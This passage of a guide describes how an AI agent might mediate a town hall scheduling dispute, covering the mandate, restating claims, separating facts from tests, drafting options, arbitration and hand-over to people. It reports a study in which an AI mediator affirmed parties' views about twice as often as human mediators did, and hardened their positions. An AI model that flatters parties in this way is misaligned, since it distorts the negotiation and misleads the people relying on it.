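| Residents' association | 20 free evenings, open to all | A public hall belongs equally to everyone | Civic |

The requests add up to 80 evenings. The hall also needs 22,500 euros a year from its Fridays to stay open.

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) lists six usual stages of mediation. The mediator introduces the process, hears the parties, identifies the issues, collects possible solutions, refines them and closes with or without an agreement. The agent does much the same, but it also separates disputes about facts from disputes about which test applies, and describes what each party would lose under each option, in that party's own terms.

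### Confirm the mandate

The council has asked the agent to mediate. The agent first checks that the three groups agree to mediation and that the council, which owns the hall, will honour a settlement. It explains that it can't impose anything and that anybody may leave. It also tells them that the council has limited the talks to Fridays and ruled out a larger subsidy. The association may well object that taxes should pay for a public hall. The agent can't grant that, but it can record the objection and say that only the council can lift the limit.

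The agent should also ask who each speaker represents. The association has 200 members in a town of 9,000, and a youth club that wants some Fridays may not have heard about the talks.

This step rests on reasoning and on legal practice, such as the rule in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) that both parties must consent. Neither is evidence that a clear mandate makes settlements last.

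### Restate each claim and ask for corrections

The agent talks to each party alone for about ten minutes, writes down the claim with its reason, and asks what it got wrong. Suppose it writes that the company deserves 20 evenings because it puts on good plays for a loyal audience. The company's secretary replies that some of the plays are terrible. What matters is that the members' parents built the stage, and that the members still look after the lights everybody uses. The agent's first version would have invited a comparison of audiences, which the promoter would win. (Language models make such labelling errors often enough that the agent should expect a few.)

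*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested private conversations of this kind. Thirty-eight students prepared for an invented quarrel between roommates by talking to either a professional mediator or an AI system built on GPT-4o. The AI inferred what students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with the human mediators' 0.95. But 36.6% of its messages affirmed what the student had said, about twice the human rate. Afterward, its students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while the human mediators' students rated them as less important.

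In a second study with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to challenge vague answers and had a stricter checking module review each message. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, but they don't report whether the students' positions also stopped hardening. Both samples were small, and the AI's accuracy in inferring preferences doesn't show that it would have understood the secretary's reason. Bergen and Kraus also warn that an AI summary may misrepresent a party's interests. The agent should therefore ask questions and restate the answers without praising anyone's position, and use only restatements the party has approved.

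The agent then brings the parties together and reads out all three claims. Evidence from human mediation favours keeping them together for most of the process. The Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016) draws on observations of 116 cases, most of them about contracts, with 269 participants. The more time participants spent in private sessions, the more they felt that the mediator had pressured them, and the more likely the case was to return to court for enforcement within a year. Private sessions had no detectable effect on whether people reached an agreement.

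The researchers allowed for how hostile and complicated each case was, but mediators may still have separated people whose talks were already failing. The Supreme Court of Ohio's overview of mediation research (2018) distinguishes private meetings held beforehand to build trust, which mostly seem to help, from private sessions during the mediation, which have mixed effects. So a short private conversation followed by a joint meeting has some support, though all of it comes from mediation by humans.

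Reflecting people's feelings and interests back to them had a smaller effect in Maryland. Participants were more likely to report that the other side had taken responsibility and apologised, but the researchers found no long-term effects.

### Separate the facts from the tests

At the joint meeting the parties make a number of assertions, which the agent sorts by what could settle them.

| Assertion | In dispute | What could settle it |
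|---|---|---|
| The hall needs 22,500 euros a year | Fact | Three years of accounts |
| The company's members maintain the lights | Fact | A visit, repair receipts |
| Nobody would come to the free evenings | Fact | Past attendance, or a trial month |
| Forty years in the hall should count for something | Test | An agreement between the parties, or an existing rule |
| A public hall should not go to whoever pays most | Test | An agreement between the parties, or an existing rule |

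The agent gets the accounts from the council and asks the promoter whether she would still pay 900 euros an evening if she got fewer than 40. Suppose that she would, and that the 22,500 euros already include heating and cleaning for every Friday. Then

22,500 ÷ 900 = 25 paid evenings

52 − 25 = 27 evenings left

The question about heating could easily have changed the answer. If heating each unpaid evening cost another 50 euros, 26 paid evenings would leave the hall 400 euros short, and it would need 27.

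The parties now have less to argue about. The association has to accept that some evenings must earn money unless the subsidy grows. The promoter can't claim that the hall needs to sell her 40 evenings. But the accounts don't show who should have the other 27.

Settling facts before proposing solutions is sensible, but no experiment here shows that it helps. Chen and colleagues' simulated mediator also worked in this order, but the system gave it the facts, so the simulation didn't test whether a model can establish them. The agent should attach the source document for every figure it uses, to avoid invented sources like those in the Quebec award. The distinction between facts and tests comes from Boltanski and Thévenot's theory, and its value in mediation is so far only an inference.

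### Draft the options

The agent asks the parties for proposals before making any of its own. This is the best-supported step. In the Maryland cases, asking participants for solutions, summarising them and checking how they would work was the only strategy associated with more agreements, and it was also associated with fewer returns to court for enforcement. When mediators offered more of their own opinions and solutions, participants were less likely to say months later that the outcome was working. These mediators were all human, and people might react differently to suggestions from an AI.

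Suppose the discussion produces four options.

| Option | Promoter | Company | Association | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the promoter all 40 | 40 | 6 | 6 | 36,000 euros |
| Put the company first | 25 | 20 | 7 | 22,500 euros |
| Put the association first | 25 | 7 | 20 | 22,500 euros |
| Compromise | 25 | 13 | 14 | 22,500 euros |

Selling all 40 is a better option than it looks because it brings in 13,500 euros more than the hall needs, which could pay for evenings elsewhere. If the school gym costs 300 euros an evening, the association's 20 free evenings there would cost 6,000 euros, leaving the town with 7,500 euros. The company could then have all 12 remaining Fridays in the hall, only one fewer than under the compromise. An agent that dismissed this option because it sounded commercial would be applying its own default order.

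Whether the plan works depends on what the association meant by "open to all". If it mainly wants free events, the gym may be enough, and the parties should probably take the deal. In this case the association refuses, saying it objects to the inequality of holding free events in a gym on the edge of town while people who can afford tickets use the hall on the square. The agent then sets out what each party would lose under each of the two main options.

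| Party | If the promoter gets all 40 | Under the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | Nothing | 15 evenings she could have sold tickets for |
| Company | 14 evenings, and most of its life in the hall its members' parents helped to build | 7 evenings, and one of its three yearly plays |
| Association | 14 free evenings, with ability to pay deciding who uses most of a public building | 6 free evenings, with almost half the Fridays still going to a business |

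Points like those Hale and Gratch used might have shown the agent how much the company cares about its evenings, but not why, and here the reason leads to a better offer. Boltanski and Thévenot observe that tidying a familiar place for a stranger destroys much of what made it easy for its usual occupants to use. If concerts and plays alternated, the company would have to clear the stage every other week. Thirteen consecutive Fridays span a quarter of the year, so the company could have one unbroken season and leave its set in place between performances. It accepts 13 evenings on that condition, and the association takes the one left over.

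The parties put the compromise into three things:

- A charter fixes the numbers for three years. It also sets a rule for changing them, which is that the number of paid evenings equals the yearly cost divided by the rent per evening, rounded up. If costs rise to 24,300 euros, the promoter gets two more evenings, and the company and the association give up one each.
- Published accounts list the rent, but also who used the hall and how many people came to the free evenings, so that money doesn't gradually become the only measure.
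- A programming committee with one member from each party chooses the dates.

The plan has two weak points. The rent covers the cost exactly, so one cancelled concert would leave the hall 900 euros short unless the promoter has to pay for every evening she reserves. The parties also depend on each other unequally. The company and the association need the promoter's rent, and the promoter needs the company's lights, but nobody much needs the association, so its 14 evenings would probably be cut first when money is tight. It would be more secure if its volunteers staffed the door on all 52 Fridays. The evidence for these devices comes from a few case studies of what makes compromises last, none of which involved an AI mediator.

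### Let each party attack the compromise

The agent invites objections before anybody signs. The promoter says that the hall is turning away 13,500 euros a year so that amateurs can perform for their relatives. This is external criticism, because she wants price to decide the remaining evenings too, and better accounts can't answer it. The agent should confirm that her figure is correct. It can add that, in her own terms, she gains 25 dates a year at a fixed rent for three years, with no rival able to outbid her. It shouldn't tell her that the company's history and the free evenings are worth 13,500 euros. Nobody agreed to that valuation, and the other two parties might take it as an insult.

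The company complains that a charter treats old friends like tenants. The agent can't refute this, because a quota is less personal than a handshake agreement. It asks what the old agreement used to protect, and the secretary mentions the key to the lighting cupboard. The charter can name the company as keeper of the stage and its lights, which takes nothing away from the others.

The association first objects that the company owes its evenings to its chairman's friendship with the mayor. That is partly a question of fact, so the agent asks for the minutes of past allocations and proposes that committee members declare such ties and stay out of the decisions they affect. The association also objects that a public hall shouldn't depend on a business at all. The agent replies that, with the present subsidy, the hall would close without the rent and there would be no free evenings. It should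 add that this doesn't make the subsidy right, and that the association can still take the matter to the council.

If somebody then asks what principle justifies 13 evenings for forty years of plays and 14 for equal access, the agent should say there isn't one. If one of the parties can't accept that, it's better to find out before signing.

Boltanski and Thévenot's theory predicts attacks like these, but the replies rest only on reasoning. The Maryland findings do give the agent a reason not to defend the plan as its own. The agent should let the parties answer each other where it can.

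### If the agent has to decide

Suppose the three groups and the council want a binding decision instead. The agent starts with the hall's own rules. If they require every Friday that isn't needed to cover costs to go to free public events, the promoter gets 25 evenings and the association gets its 20. The company can have the remaining 7 only if it stops charging for tickets. This is much worse for the company than the compromise, but the agent has to apply the rule.

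If there is no such rule, the parties can authorise the agent to decide by what is fair, though UNCITRAL notes that some legal systems don't have this kind of arbitration. The parties might instruct the agent to keep the hall open first and then treat the two local groups equally. The first instruction gives the promoter 25 evenings, which leaves 27 to divide equally between the two groups, so the agent has to draw lots for the odd evening or alternate it from year to year. In mediation, the company gave up that evening in return for an unbroken season, without anyone having to justify the difference.

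Even with a rule or an authorised test, the agent can order the parties to form a committee but can't make them cooperate on it.

In *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared small claims that went through mediation or settlement talks (alternative dispute resolution, or ADR) with claims that went to trial without them. The cases that settled were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. Some of that difference may exist because people who are willing to settle are also more willing to pay.

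As a middle course, the agent could give an advisory decision with its reasons, and the council or a human arbitrator could then make the binding one. The American Arbitration Association allows advisory decisions if the parties choose this at the start, but its own AI-led process wouldn't suit this dispute because it is for two-party disputes.

European law also favours leaving the final decision to a person. A passage of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, classes AI as high-risk if it helps dispute-resolution bodies interpret facts and law and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. It adds, referring mainly to judges, that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 include arbitration in this category. The rules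 for stand-alone high-risk systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

### When a person should take over

The agent should immediately hand the case to a person if a party asks for one, or in any of the following situations.

| What happens | Who takes over | Support for handing over |
|---|---|---|
| A party rejects the agent's restatement twice | A human mediator | Reasoning, plus the low agreement on labels even among people |
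| The recommendation changes when the agent hears the parties in a different order | A human mediator | Tests in which models sided with whoever told the story |
| A key fact depends on whether a witness is honest | A human arbitrator or a court | Reasoning, and the limits that the American Arbitration Association sets for its own tool |
| Somebody seems afraid to speak or to refuse | A human mediator, who can meet that person alone | Reasoning |
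| The deal would degrade people who are not in the room | The council or a court | Moral argument |
| No rule or agreement says which test applies, and the parties want a ruling | The council | The law of arbitration |

The limit of two rejections is arbitrary, but without some limit the agent could keep rewording the secretary's claim until she gave up and approved it. The agent should also set the limits before the talks begin, because a promoter who is losing the argument has a reason to ask for a human halfway through.

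The person who takes over should receive the approved restatements, the documents, and a list of what the parties have settled and what they still dispute. The agent should leave out anything a party told it in confidence. It should also hold back its draft decision until that person has reached a provisional view, so that the draft doesn't influence their view.
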